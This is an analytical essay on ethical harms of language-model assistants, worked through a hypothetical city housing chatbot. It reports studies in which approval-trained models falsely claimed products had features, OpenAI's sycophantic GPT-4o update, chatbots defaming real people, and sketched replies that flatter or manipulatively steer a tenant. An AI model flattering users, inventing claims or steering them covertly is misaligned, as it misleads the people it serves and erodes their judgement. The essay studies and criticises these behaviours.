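Routledge (2025), in *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, objects that Frankfurt's complaint was a moral one about people who pursue an ulterior motive without regard for the truth. Without that motive, the charge loses its force. An actor rehearsing a part is also indifferent to whether the lines are true, but we don't call the rehearsal bullshit. Routledge adds that a model can track truth indirectly, as a compass helps a walker find geographic north although it responds only to a magnetic field. For example, the most likely next word after "Shakespeare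 wrote Romeo and" also makes the sentence true. How well this works depends on the training text and the later stages of training.

The compass comparison is a good answer to the claim that all output, even when correct, is bullshit. The point about motives is weaker. A chatbot may have no motives, but the company that trains it wants satisfied customers, and training it to satisfy them can make its output less truthful.

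*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a simulated shop where a customer wanted a certain feature. The researchers controlled what information the assistant had about whether the cheapest product offered it, and compared small Llama models before and after training that rewarded immediate user satisfaction. When the assistant had no information about the feature, one model claimed that the product had it in 20.9% of cases before the training and 84.5% afterwards. When the information showed that the feature was missing, false claims rose from 11.8% to 67.9% of cases.

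The researchers also compared what a model claimed with the probability it gave to the same statement in a multiple-choice question. Their "Bullshit Index" is

1 − |*r*|

where *r* is the correlation between the two. An honest speaker would have an *r* near 1 and a systematic liar an *r* near −1, so both would score close to 0. A speaker whose claims had nothing to do with their beliefs would score close to 1. In the shop, the training changed what the model claimed more than what it seemed to represent as true.

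The models were old and small, and the researchers had deliberately trained them for approval, so the percentages don't describe commercial assistants. The experiment still gives the city a reason not to train its assistant on tenants' satisfaction ratings, since tenants like to hear that they qualify. Flattery is a closely related problem. However, "bullshit" is a hard category for auditors to apply consistently. When Liang and colleagues asked people to identify forms of it, such as empty rhetoric and vague qualifiers, agreement between raters ranged from 0.03 to 0.18 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

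Wachter and colleagues prefer the term "careless speech", which can be used without any view about what a model wants. They apply it to answers to factual questions that an average user would reasonably take as true but that have at least one of several faults, including falsehood, one-sided sources, missing context, no sign of uncertainty, no reference, or a reference that doesn't support the claim. They reject the label "bullshit" because developers do train models towards truth, among other aims. The carelessness is in the developers' decisions, so a person can be responsible for it.

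The definition is so wide that if the assistant replies "15 June" without a source, it has produced careless speech even though the date is right. An assessor can use the list to find faults but must still judge how serious each one is, because a false date is worse than a missing source.

### False beliefs and informed choices

Wachter and colleagues call the first effect of careless speech "the harm of being misinformed". It occurs as soon as someone forms a false belief, before they lose any money or housing. Whether the belief also interferes with their autonomy depends on what they are trying to decide. If the assistant tells a tenant the wrong year for the town hall's construction, the tenant is misinformed, but their decisions are no worse. If it gives the wrong application deadline, the tenant may spend early June looking after a sick parent and plan to apply afterwards, without being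 able to weigh the parent's needs against the real deadline.

True statements can undermine a choice in the same way. "Applications close on 15 June" is correct, but it misleads a tenant if proof of income is due by 1 June and the assistant leaves that out.

Unwarranted confidence is a separate fault. Suppose the assistant has no reliable information, guesses 15 June and is right. The tenant applies on time and loses nothing, but the confident wording removed their reason to check. If the city knew that the assistant presented guesses as facts, it has arguably wronged this tenant without harming them, as it did the tenant who had already applied in May.

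### False claims about people

Someone who reads a false deadline can look it up, but a false claim about a person often reaches other people, and its subject may never hear of it. *AI Gossip* (Krueger and Osler, 2025) collects several cases from 2023. ChatGPT falsely claimed that an Australian mayor had been convicted of bribery and imprisoned, that an American radio host had embezzled money from a charity, and that a law professor had groped students on a trip to Alaska. It cited a nonexistent Washington Post article for the last claim.

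Krueger and Osler argue that such output is gossip as well as bullshit. They define gossip as talk between a speaker and a listener about an absent person that goes beyond common knowledge and usually accuses that person of breaking a norm. A chatbot's friendly, personal tone makes the listener more inclined to believe it. Krueger and Osler expect such gossip to damage reputations, cause shame, and put people on informal blacklists without their knowledge. Landlords already use software to screen tenants, and they mention one American company that settled a discrimination case and agreed to stop using its algorithm.

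Krueger and Osler are less convincing when they argue that chatbots also gossip with one another. Their example is Kevin Roose, a New York Times reporter who published an unsettling conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Chatbots from other companies later produced hostile descriptions of him, and one reply ended with "I hate Kevin Roose". Krueger and Osler point out that people had not been making these particular accusations. But as they also report, the accusations probably arose because online discussion of the article entered later models' training text. A model can turn that discussion into a new accusation without getting it from another model.

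Suppose a caseworker in a housing office asks the assistant to summarise an application, and the summary mentions an eviction that never happened. Calling this "gossip" would understate the danger, because a colleague might discount a rumour but has good reason to believe a case file. As with the remark about migrant families, the applicant loses standing with the caseworker and can't correct a claim they haven't seen, but here there is no stereotype for a filter to catch. The city could require every statement about an applicant's history to cite its source document, and let applicants read the summary.

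### Unfair treatment of people as knowers

A summary can be unfair without containing a false statement. The assistant might write that one tenant "reports" a broken boiler and that another, with a foreign surname, "claims" the same. Both sentences are accurate, so a count of errors would miss the difference, but the word "claims" could lead the caseworker to doubt the second tenant. The philosopher Miranda Fricker calls this testimonial injustice, in which prejudice leads people to give a speaker less credibility than they deserve. It is one kind of epistemic injustice, a wrong done to people as knowers. She also describes a second kind, which arises when a society lacks the shared concepts people need to make sense of their own experience, as happened to women before the term "sexual harassment" existed.

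Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed extended the idea to AI in *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (2024). They discuss models that amplify existing prejudice about who is credible, people who use models to discredit others, models that misrepresent some people's experiences, and unequal access to information, for example between speakers of different languages. The homogenising effect that Wachter and colleagues describe is another example. A model favours what its training text repeats most often, so majority accounts of history can displace those of minorities.

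Unequal access is the easiest of these for the city to measure. Suppose tenants ask the assistant 20,000 questions about deadlines in a year, and it gets 600 (3%) wrong. If it gets 320 of 16,000 questions wrong in the majority language (2%) and 280 of 4,000 wrong in other languages (7%), the other languages account for a fifth of the questions but nearly half of the errors. This difference is not visible in the 3% average, and the tenants who get the worst information may also find it hardest to check.

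### Trust in shared information

A clerk who tells a tenant the deadline vouches for it. Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, argues that people normally pass on knowledge in this way. A cooperative speaker cares about getting things right for the listener, which is a form of respect. Within a joint activity, people ought to return the respect that others have for them. Since nobody owes this respect to present-day language models, Almotahari concludes that models don't have it for us and so can't make assertions. They may be more like clocks, which let people learn the time without anyone telling them.

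Critics could reply that a model may be useful and responsive enough for its output to count as assertion in a weaker sense. The city doesn't need to settle this dispute. An airport is bound by its automated announcements whether or not a loudspeaker can assert anything, and the assistant's replies on an official website similarly encourage tenants to rely on the city. Each false date the assistant gives then reduces the trust that the city's letters and clerks also depend on.

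Tenants, however, need their trust to match the assistant's actual reliability, so it would be a mistake to aim simply for more trust. In *Chatbot apologies*, Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025) told Microsoft's Copilot that its bad information had cost the user $130. It apologised with apparent sympathy and offered to provide the correct information this time. Magnus and colleagues argue that a chatbot can't really apologise, because it can't take responsibility or commit itself to doing better. Yet they cite research in which such messages helped to sustain customers' trust after a failure. Such an apology can leave a tenant more trusting even though the assistant makes errors as often as before.

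Wachter and colleagues fear that many small inaccuracies could gradually wear down shared knowledge as later models are trained on text that earlier ones produced. They acknowledge that this harm is hard to measure. The mechanism is plausible, but they support it mostly with argument rather than observation.

In 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC ran the largest check of AI news answers, in which journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed about 3,000 replies from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the replies. Sourcing was seriously deficient in 31%, and 20% had major problems with accuracy. The 20% figure is the closest to an error rate, so quoting 45% as the share of false answers overstates the result. Broadcasters compete with these assistants for audiences, although that doesn't make their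 journalists wrong about the facts.

OpenAI and Google have since released several newer models, so the study is evidence about 2025 models. Even a current average error rate would be a poor guide to how often a model gets a housing deadline wrong. As Kalai and colleagues observe, models seldom make mistakes about frequently mentioned facts, such as Einstein's birthday, but local facts are harder. The city has to measure its own error rate by comparing a random sample of replies with the official dates.

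### Links, warnings and "I don't know"

If 40% of the 600 tenants who get a wrong date in the year act on it without checking, 240 people are misled. Not all of them lose a flat, since a tenant who is given too early a date merely hurries. But they all plan around a wrong date. The city has several ways to reduce their number.

Each answer could link to the official page. If this lowers the share of tenants who act without checking from 40% to 25%, the number misled falls from 240 to 150. But some tenants may treat the link as proof and never open it. If the share rises to 50%, the assistant misleads 300 people. A link can also lead to a page that doesn't support the answer. In December 2023, Wachter and colleagues asked Bing's chatbot why Boris Johnson, the former British prime minister, had been indicted. He never had been, but the chatbot invented a scandal and linked to a real Financial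 Times article about something else.

Expressing uncertainty works only if the doubtful answers really are wrong more often. A notice under every reply that the assistant can make mistakes gives tenants no reason to check one answer rather than another. Suppose instead that it marks 2,000 answers as uncertain, that these include 400 of the 600 errors, and that only 10% of the tenants who receive a marked wrong answer act without checking. The number misled is then

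400 × 0.10 + 200 × 0.40 = 120

If the assistant put the same 2,000 warnings on answers at random, they would cover only about 60 errors, and 222 people would still be misled.

The assistant could also decline to answer those 2,000 questions and give the housing office's telephone number. Only the 200 unmarked errors would remain, so 80 people would be misled. But 1,600 tenants would no longer get a correct answer from it. If 5% of the 2,000 never phone, 100 people would have no date. They would at least know that they don't have it, so they could decide what to do better than someone with a false date, but they may still not get a flat.

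| Approach | Tenants misled | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 240 | |
| Link to the official page | 150, or 300 if the link only reassures | Tenants must read the page |
| Warning on 2,000 doubtful answers | 120 | Tenants check 1,600 correct answers |
| "I don't know" for the same 2,000 | 80 | 1,600 correct answers withheld |

The shares of tenants who check are assumptions, and a trial with real tenants could easily change the order. Choosing between a warning and silence also requires judging how bad a false date is. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, answering the 2,000 doubtful questions scores 1,600 − 400 = 1,200, so the assistant should answer. If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm, the score is 1,600 − 3,600 = −2,000, and the assistant should not answer. Kalai and colleagues considered it impractical to base the penalties in general tests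 on real harms, because these differ between uses and users. A city that knows how much a missed deadline harms its tenants can set a penalty much more easily.

For deadlines, it can avoid most of the problem by having the assistant copy the date from the city's records instead of generating it. The date would still be wrong if the records were out of date or the assistant looked up the wrong housing scheme. Links, warnings and silence matter more for questions that can't be answered from the records, such as whether a tenant whose partner lives abroad counts as a single applicant. For these questions, the assistant can quote the rule, link to it, and pass the question to a caseworker.

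## Influence on users and respect for autonomy

An assistant can get every fact right and still take over a user's decision. Suppose a tenant has a secure city flat and a partner of eight months who lives in another town. The tenant writes that they have more or less decided to give up the flat and move in with the partner, and asks whether this is the right thing to do. The answer depends on what the tenant values, not on the city's records, and the assistant's reply may change how the tenant weighs those values.

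### Three accounts of autonomy

For Kant, a will is autonomous when it follows laws it gives itself through reason, and not when impulses or other people's wishes rule it. He meant moral principles that everyone could follow, so his account gives little help with choosing a home. The account applies to the tenant's case through his related demand never to use people merely as means. A lying promise violates that demand because the victim can't agree to a plan they don't know about. Similarly, if a reply influences the tenant only while they can't see how it works, they have had no chance to agree to that influence.

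The legal philosopher Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), describes autonomous people as part authors of their own lives. They need the mental abilities to form and carry out plans, an adequate range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation. Raz imagines a man trapped in a pit with enough food, who can decide when to eat and sleep but nothing important. The tenant is much better off than this man, but if the city would let them keep the flat during a trial period and the assistant leaves this out, they lose that option just as they would if the city had abolished it.

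Feminist philosophers developed relational accounts of autonomy partly in response to an ideal of the self-sufficient person. People learn to make decisions from parents, teachers and friends, and they can lose confidence in their own judgement when others keep belittling it. Some of these philosophers treat good relationships as a cause of autonomy, while others think that certain relationships, such as being answerable to others for one's choices, are part of what autonomy is. On either view, the tenant does not become less autonomous by asking for advice, though the advice might leave them better or worse at judging for themselves.

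### Leaving people alone and helping them decide

Respecting people's autonomy mainly takes restraint, while promoting it takes work, such as explaining the options or giving them more time. Everyone owes others this restraint, but whether someone also owes help depends on their role. A housing office that invites people to ask for advice should tell the tenant that the wait for another city flat is about six years, but a stranger who overhears the tenant's plan on a bus does not have to mention it.

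An assistant that gives the tenant only a link to the notice form doesn't interfere with their decision, but it doesn't help them make it either. If it made the tenant answer ten questions about the relationship before showing the form, it would be helping too much, because it would be interfering with the decision in order to improve it.

### Persuasion, nudging, manipulation and coercion

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence. In full, manipulators intentionally and covertly influence someone's decision by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. An influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it by trying to work out what was affecting them. Their distinctions give an assessor three questions to ask about a reply:

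1. Does it constrain the tenant's options until only one is rational? "Give notice by Friday or we will stop your repairs" is coercion.
2. Does it offer reasons that the tenant can examine? "If you give up the flat, the wait for another is about six years" is rational persuasion.
3. Does it exploit a weakness in a way the tenant can't easily notice? "Most tenants in your position have already moved", with no evidence behind it, is manipulation, because it plays on people's tendency to follow the crowd.

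A nudge, a term popularized by the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, changes the setting of a choice to influence the outcome. Susser and colleagues consider only some nudges manipulative. A nutrition label openly helps people think, but a cafeteria that puts the salad at eye level relies on diners not noticing, though they add that the benefits may justify it. On the city's website, a plain warning that nobody can withdraw a notice would be an open nudge. Putting the "give notice" button first because people tend to click the first button would be a hidden one.

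Some defenders of nudging reply that every choice has to be presented in some way, and the assistant has to mention something first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) responds with the example of a crowded subway car. Passengers can't help bumping into one another, but this doesn't excuse a job candidate who deliberately bumps a rival out of the door to make him late for the interview. Similarly, the city has to choose some order, but it doesn't have to choose the one that empties the most flats.

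The encyclopedia also raises a difficulty for the definition, since nagging and guilt trips are usually obvious to the person on the receiving end. Susser and colleagues suspect that these are mostly failed attempts at hidden influence. That is hard to believe of an assistant that mentions the thirty families on the waiting list every time the tenant hesitates. The tenant can see what the assistant is doing, and the pressure is still objectionable. An assessor should therefore look for pressure as well as concealment. But the term should not be widened to cover everything between reasoned argument and irresistible threats, a common classification in medical ethics according to Blumenthal-Barby (2012), in *Between Reason and Coercion*, because a kind tone of voice would then count as manipulation.

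*Autonomy and online manipulation*, a response to Susser and colleagues, argues that a person can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous, so anyone who claims a loss of autonomy has to test for it. The tenant, for example, might read the line about other tenants moving, think for a week and decide for their own reasons. This objection is sound about the effects of manipulation, but a failed attempt can still wrong the tenant, just as it can be wrong to tell a lie that nobody believes.

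### Influence that nobody intended

Susser and colleagues hold that manipulation requires an intention, and a language model may have none. Sometimes the intention clearly belongs to someone else. If city officials instruct the assistant to encourage tenants to leave and to keep quiet about it, the officials are manipulating the tenants through the assistant.

Influence is harder to evaluate when nobody intends it. A shop might try a thousand wordings for its "buy" button and keep the one that sells most, without asking why it sells. If that wording works by frightening lonely customers, the shop exploits their loneliness although nobody planned to, and the customers cannot tell. Training a language model on users' reactions can work in much the same way. Klenk argues that we need some way to evaluate influence that has no identifiable human intention behind it. One proposal among philosophers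 is to check whether any concern for giving people good reasons was missing, instead of looking for a bad aim.

That proposal fits the shop better than a strict requirement of intention, although it risks classing merely thoughtless people as manipulators. The choice of definition matters less for prevention than for blame, because the tenant's decision suffers equally with or without intention, and because a developer who discovers the effect and keeps it to bring users back then has the intention that was missing.

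### How approval rewards flattery

The best-documented influence of this kind is sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear. A sycophantic model may agree with a false statement or approve of whatever the user has done or plans to do.

Developers often train a second model, called a preference model, to predict which of two replies people will prefer. It gives each reply a score. If *d* is the score of reply A minus the score of reply B, a common formula is

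probability that people prefer A = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*⁻ᵈ)

If people choose a flattering reply over a frank one 60% of the time, the formula scores the flattering reply higher by ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4) ≈ 0.41. The developer then trains the language model to produce replies with high scores. Because the flattering reply scores higher every time, a mild preference among the raters can become a strong tendency in the model.

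Other signals can counteract this. If a separate score for sound advice puts the frank reply 0.30 ahead, the frank reply scores higher overall until the weight on approval exceeds about three-quarters of the weight on sound advice. Above that, the flattering reply scores higher, even if nobody decided to favour flattery.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* adds that the updated model endorsed harmful and delusional statements. OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

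Before the launch, automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was "slightly off", but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and went ahead. It completed the release on 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions two days later, and began restoring the previous version on 28 April. It called the launch the wrong decision and promised to let concerns like the testers' block future releases even when user trials look good. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it also promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is a better measure than momentary approval, but people can be satisfied for years with an adviser who never contradicts them.

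### What flattery does to people's judgement

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured both how often models flatter and what flattery does. They gave 11 models a total of 11,587 prompts and calculated

endorsement rate = replies that approve ÷ (replies that approve + replies that disapprove)

When people asked for general advice, human advisers endorsed what the person had done or planned 39% of the time, and the models did so 48 percentage points more often on average. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing only posts in which the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models sided with the posters 51% of the time. The Decoder, a technology news site, gives the example of someone who had hung rubbish on a tree because a park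 had no bins. The most popular human answer was that visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o's answer called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and expressed regret about the lack of bins.

These rates exclude replies that took no explicit side. For the advice questions, that left a median of only 885 of 3,027 replies per model. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, so the results are better evidence that this way of training tends to produce flattery than of how much current models flatter.

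The experiments on people provide more lasting evidence. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four Reddit disputes and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their actions. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. According to the 2025 preprint of the same title, the researchers instructed one version to treat the participant's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified. Afterwards, everyone rated on seven-point scales how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The table compares the average ratings of participants who received approval with those of participants who received disapproval.

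| Experiment | People | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 points (62% higher) | −1.45 points (28% lower) |
| Imagined conflict, with a "human" or "AI" label | 801 | +1.53 points (43% higher) | −1.03 points (21% lower) |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 points (25% higher) | −0.49 points (10% lower) |

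Neither a warm tone nor a label saying whether an AI had written the reply made a significant difference to these judgements. People trusted a reply less when they thought an AI had written it, but it influenced them just as much. Flattering replies mentioned the other person in the conflict less often, which may partly explain their effect. Participants also rated flattering replies as better, and in the live chat they were 13% more inclined to return to the flattering version.

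None of the experiments included a neutral chatbot because, Cheng and colleagues explain, readers often took neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from the disapproving version making people unusually contrite. In the live chat, nobody had established who was at fault, so participants who became surer they were right may have been right. The imagined disputes support the claim that flattery distorts judgement, and the live chat shows that a short conversation can change people's views of their own lives. Neither measured whether anyone later apologised.

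The finding about the missing other person is the most relevant to the tenant. A reply that dwells on how brave the move is will probably say little about whose name would be on the partner's lease.

### Disempowerment in real conversations

Experiments can't show how often people hand over their judgement in ordinary use. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for this in *Who's in Charge?*, a study of 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. The study was led from Anthropic, which makes Claude. They define people as disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs about it are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Because a transcript rarely reveals someone's values, they mostly measured the potential for each of these. Claude models rated that potential as none, mild, moderate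 or severe, so that no researcher had to see the conversations.

Severe potential to distort someone's view of reality, for instance by confirming a delusion, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe cases of handing over moral judgements or personal decisions were rarer. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software, which made up about 40% of all conversations. At the 0.076% rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 with severe potential to distort a user's view of reality. The city's assistant, with 100,000 conversations a month, would have 76, but its mix of topics is so different that this figure is a reason to measure the actual rate, not a reliable estimate of it.

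Fewer conversations showed signs that this potential had been realised. In 0.048% of conversations, users had apparently adopted distorted beliefs or acted on them. In 0.018%, they had acted against their own values. Typically, they sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted and then regretted it, with remarks such as "It wasn't me." These figures are probably too low, since people who regret something don't always return to tell the chatbot.

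The ratings are rough. More than 95% fell within one level of a human's rating, but that is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. What counts as disempowering is also open to dispute. In a separate test, the researchers had a preference model pick the best of up to 32 replies to prompts designed to invite deference, and found that it neither clearly encouraged nor discouraged disempowering replies. But they classed a direct answer to a question about values as disempowering, and a reply that referred users back to their own values as not disempowering. An honest opinion with reasons is ordinary persuasion by Susser and colleagues' test. The tenant asked a question, and answering "I'd keep the flat for now, because you can't get it back" treats them as someone who can weigh an argument.

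### Emotional dependence

People may also come to need a chatbot for comfort or to get through the day. In conversations that Sharma and colleagues rated as showing moderate or severe attachment, users most often treated Claude as a substitute therapist, and many treated it as a romantic partner. Some users who relied on it heavily asked whether to shower or eat first. About a quarter of those showing moderate or severe reliance had no working support from other people.

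That last figure could mean that chatbots are displacing friends and family, or that people who have already lost them are turning to chatbots. Single transcripts can't show which is true, but randomised trials can. Sharma and colleagues cite two such trials, and neither found a discernible long-term benefit to well-being from sustained use. The lack of benefit weakens the case for designing systems that people become attached to, though it doesn't show that they cause harm.

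Attachment to a chatbot also gives the company that runs it power over users. Klenk describes "update blues", the grief some people feel when a software change alters a chatbot they have grown close to. *The Illusion of Friendship* (Islam, 2026) recounts the case of Chris Smith, who proposed to a chatbot called Sol while living with his family and was very upset to learn that its limited memory could break the continuity of the relationship. On a relational view of autonomy, such users are in a precarious position because the company can change or withdraw the chatbot without asking them.

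Islam argues that a chatbot can't be a true friend because it has no consciousness or intentions and can't answer for what it does. He proposes teaching users how it generates text. The argument is plausible, but such teaching may have little effect. On Klenk's account, people respond to fluent text as if someone meant it even when they know better, and in the experiments of Cheng and colleagues, the "AI" label did not reduce the effect of flattery. A tenant facing eviction who is using the assistant at midnight may understand token prediction and still want it to keep talking. The office can help that tenant more by giving them the name and number of a person.

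### The objection that people want this help

Users often like the behaviour that worries researchers. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. They acknowledge that this may reflect a lasting human desire to defer to others. People hand decisions to doctors and accountants, and drivers who follow satellite navigation lose little by forgetting how to navigate by the stars. If an exhausted tenant wants someone else to draft a letter or choose a plan, it can seem disrespectful to insist that they reflect on their values first.

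The objection is right that people can rely on others and still be autonomous. It also counts against designs that withhold a straight answer for the user's own good. But how well someone can choose to rely on an adviser depends on how well they understand that adviser. Participants in the experiments often described the flattering chatbot as objective or honest, so they thought they were getting impartial advice when it was repeating their own views back to them. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues, 2026) makes a related point about format. A search engine returns a list of sources that disagree, while a chatbot usually gives one polished answer, so users may not realise that there were other answers to consider.

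In the Claude study, users who had come to believe something false still rated those conversations above average, while users who had acted against their values rated theirs well below average. Approval fell where people had noticed a problem. A thumbs-up from the other users shows that they were content, but they may still have been misled.

A fair test is whether the person would still accept the help if they knew how it worked. Someone who asks for a draft letter and gets one would, and someone who asks for encouragement before a job interview and gets plenty very likely would too. But a tenant who asks whether giving up a flat is right, and gets an enthusiastic yes, would probably object on learning that the assistant would have been equally enthusiastic about staying.

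### Three replies to the tenant

Suppose a notice takes effect after four weeks and can't be withdrawn. The city also lets tenants live elsewhere for up to six months if they keep paying the $600 monthly rent.

A flattering reply congratulates the tenant on following their heart and says they clearly know what is right. It might contain no factual errors, but the tenant asked for a second opinion and the reply only repeats their own with the authority of a public office. They still don't know about the six-month rule. On the Claude study's scale, this would be mild or moderate distortion, depending on how mistaken the tenant already was about getting another flat.

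A steering reply pushes towards an outcome someone else prefers. Because the city needs empty flats, the assistant might describe the joys of a fresh start, mention a moving grant that "ends soon" when it has no closing date, and leave out the six-month rule. It could also steer the other way, telling frightening stories about couples who split up because an official thinks tenants should never give up secure housing. Klenk points out that influence with a good aim can still use manipulative means. The frightening stories might save the tenant's home, but they would do so by scaring the tenant rather than providing the information they need.

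The third reply sets out the options with their consequences. The tenant can give notice and lose the flat for good, stay, or try living with the partner for six months at a cost of $3,600. If they put the chance of the move failing at one in five, the trial is worth its cost when avoiding a six-year wait is worth more to them than

$3,600 ÷ 0.2 = $18,000

Few tenants will want the sum, but most will want to know that the trial exists. The assistant can also ask what matters most to them and offer a call with a caseworker. One tenant might take the trial at once, while another might decline because they can't afford two rents or want to commit fully to the relationship, and either decision would be their own. If the tenant then asks for a recommendation, the assistant can give one with its reasons, and the tenant will know enough to reject it.

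The city can test which kind of reply its assistant tends to give. The assessor writes 200 versions of the tenant's question with identical facts. In 100 of them the tenant leans towards leaving, and in the other 100 towards staying. If the assistant ignores the leaning, the share of "leave" advice in the first set and the share of "stay" advice in the second can't add up to much more than 100%.

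| Assistant | Advises leaving when the tenant leans that way | Advises staying when the tenant leans that way | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flatters | 80% | 85% | 165% |
| Steers towards leaving | 95% | 5% | 100% |
| Sets out options | 10% | 10% | 20% |

A small excess over 100% is defensible because a tenant's leaning is some evidence of what they value, but an excess of 65 points is not. The steering assistant can't be detected from the sum alone, only from the large gap between its two figures. Even that gap could reflect good advice if caseworkers who saw the same facts would also nearly always recommend leaving. A low sum also needs checking, since an assistant that refuses to discuss the question would score zero.

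## Shared models and social cohesion

An assistant that steers a tenant into leaving a flat interferes with one decision. The same model may also answer millions of other people's questions about politics, news and their neighbours. A slight bias across all those answers could change how people in a society regard one another, although nobody could trace the change to a single reply.

### What social cohesion is and how researchers measure it

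*Reconsidering Social Cohesion* (Joseph Chan, Ho-Pong To and Elaine Chan, 2006) defines social cohesion as trust, a sense of belonging and a willingness to participate and help, together with the behaviour that expresses these attitudes. The definition covers relations among citizens and between citizens and the state. *The Essentials of Social Cohesion*, a 2017 literature review by David Schiefer and Jolanda van der Noll, defines it by good social relations, identification with the society and concern for the common good. The review treats shared values as a possible cause or effect of cohesion rather than part of it, so under this definition people can disagree deeply and still belong to a cohesive society.

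Researchers mostly measure cohesion with surveys. They ask a standard question about whether most people can be trusted or you can't be too careful, along with questions about attachment to the country, confidence in public institutions, voting and volunteering. To measure hostility between political parties, researchers ask people to rate their own party and the other one from 0 to 100. Someone who gives their own party 80 and the other 25 has an affective polarisation score of 55. According to the Pew Research Center, the share of Americans who think most people can be trusted fell from 46% in 1972 to 34% in 2018. Chatbots did not contribute to that fall, so a low figure today is not in itself evidence that they reduce trust.

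A single reply can demean or deceive a tenant, but nobody can be cohesive alone. Suppose the city has 500,000 residents, and each of the assistant's 1,200 bad replies a year destroys a different resident's trust in the housing office. Trust then falls by

1,200 ÷ 500,000 = 0.24 percentage points

which is far too little to show up in a survey of 1,000 people, where the margin of error is about 3 points. The city's assessor can't expect to observe damage to cohesion directly, and has to rely on evidence about how such damage could happen and about much larger systems.

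### Hostility between groups

The University of Michigan's *New language-learning algorithms risk reinforcing inequalities, social fragmentation, per U-M study* (2022) summarises a report, published before ChatGPT, in which researchers predicted that language models would increase social fragmentation. One reason was that the models would misrepresent marginalised communities and might alienate them further from public institutions. The researchers based their predictions on analogies with earlier technologies rather than on measurements.

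A language model could plausibly make a society more hostile by repeating contempt for a group to the group's neighbours, or by telling both sides of a quarrel that they are right. In experiments on flattery by Cheng and colleagues, people became less willing to repair a personal relationship. Something similar might happen between religious or political groups, but that is an inference from conflicts between individuals. The claim that chatbots have made whole societies more hostile still rests on such inferences.

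Some experiments suggest the opposite. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), American Democrats and Republicans discussed politics with a chatbot. Polarisation was lower when the chatbot defied expectations, by representing their own side and disagreeing with them or representing the other side and agreeing, than when it confirmed them. A chatbot that always sides with its user therefore looks like the worse design, though the comparison doesn't show that such a chatbot makes people more hostile than they were before.

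In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler and colleagues (2024), mainly at Google DeepMind, tested a language-model mediator called the Habermas Machine. Members of small groups in the United Kingdom wrote their opinions on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. The system drafted several group statements, predicted how each member would rank them, and chose the one with the best overall support. The members then criticised it, and the system revised it. Across the study's 5,734 participants, people preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points.

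These participants had volunteered for a polite discussion, and people can agree on the voting age without liking their opponents. The study is still evidence against any general claim that language models divide people. But it describes a tool designed to include dissenting views, and most people use chatbots trained for other purposes.

### How far chatbots change political views

Whoever controls a persuasive language model could damage social cohesion by using it to turn groups against one another or to spread one version of the facts. Changing someone's political views does not in itself damage cohesion, since campaigners do it all the time. How serious the risk is depends partly on how well such persuasion works.

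Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025, *Science*) ran the largest test of political persuasion by language models, in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. British adults talked for nine minutes on average to one of 19 models, which was instructed to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement before and after. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people retained between 36% and 42% of the initial change. Telling a model to offer facts and evidence worked better than telling it to use stories or moral appeals. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than one point. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) similarly found, in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, that customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

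In *Persuading Voters Using Human-Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, published in *Nature*, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested chatbots that argued for a candidate in the 2024 American presidential election, the 2025 Canadian federal election or the 2025 Polish presidential election. Participants knew that they were talking to an AI. Patricia Waldron (2026) reports in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* that the chatbots' effect in the United States was roughly four times that of traditional advertisements in earlier elections. Vargiu and Nai (2025) report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that about a third of this effect remained after a month.

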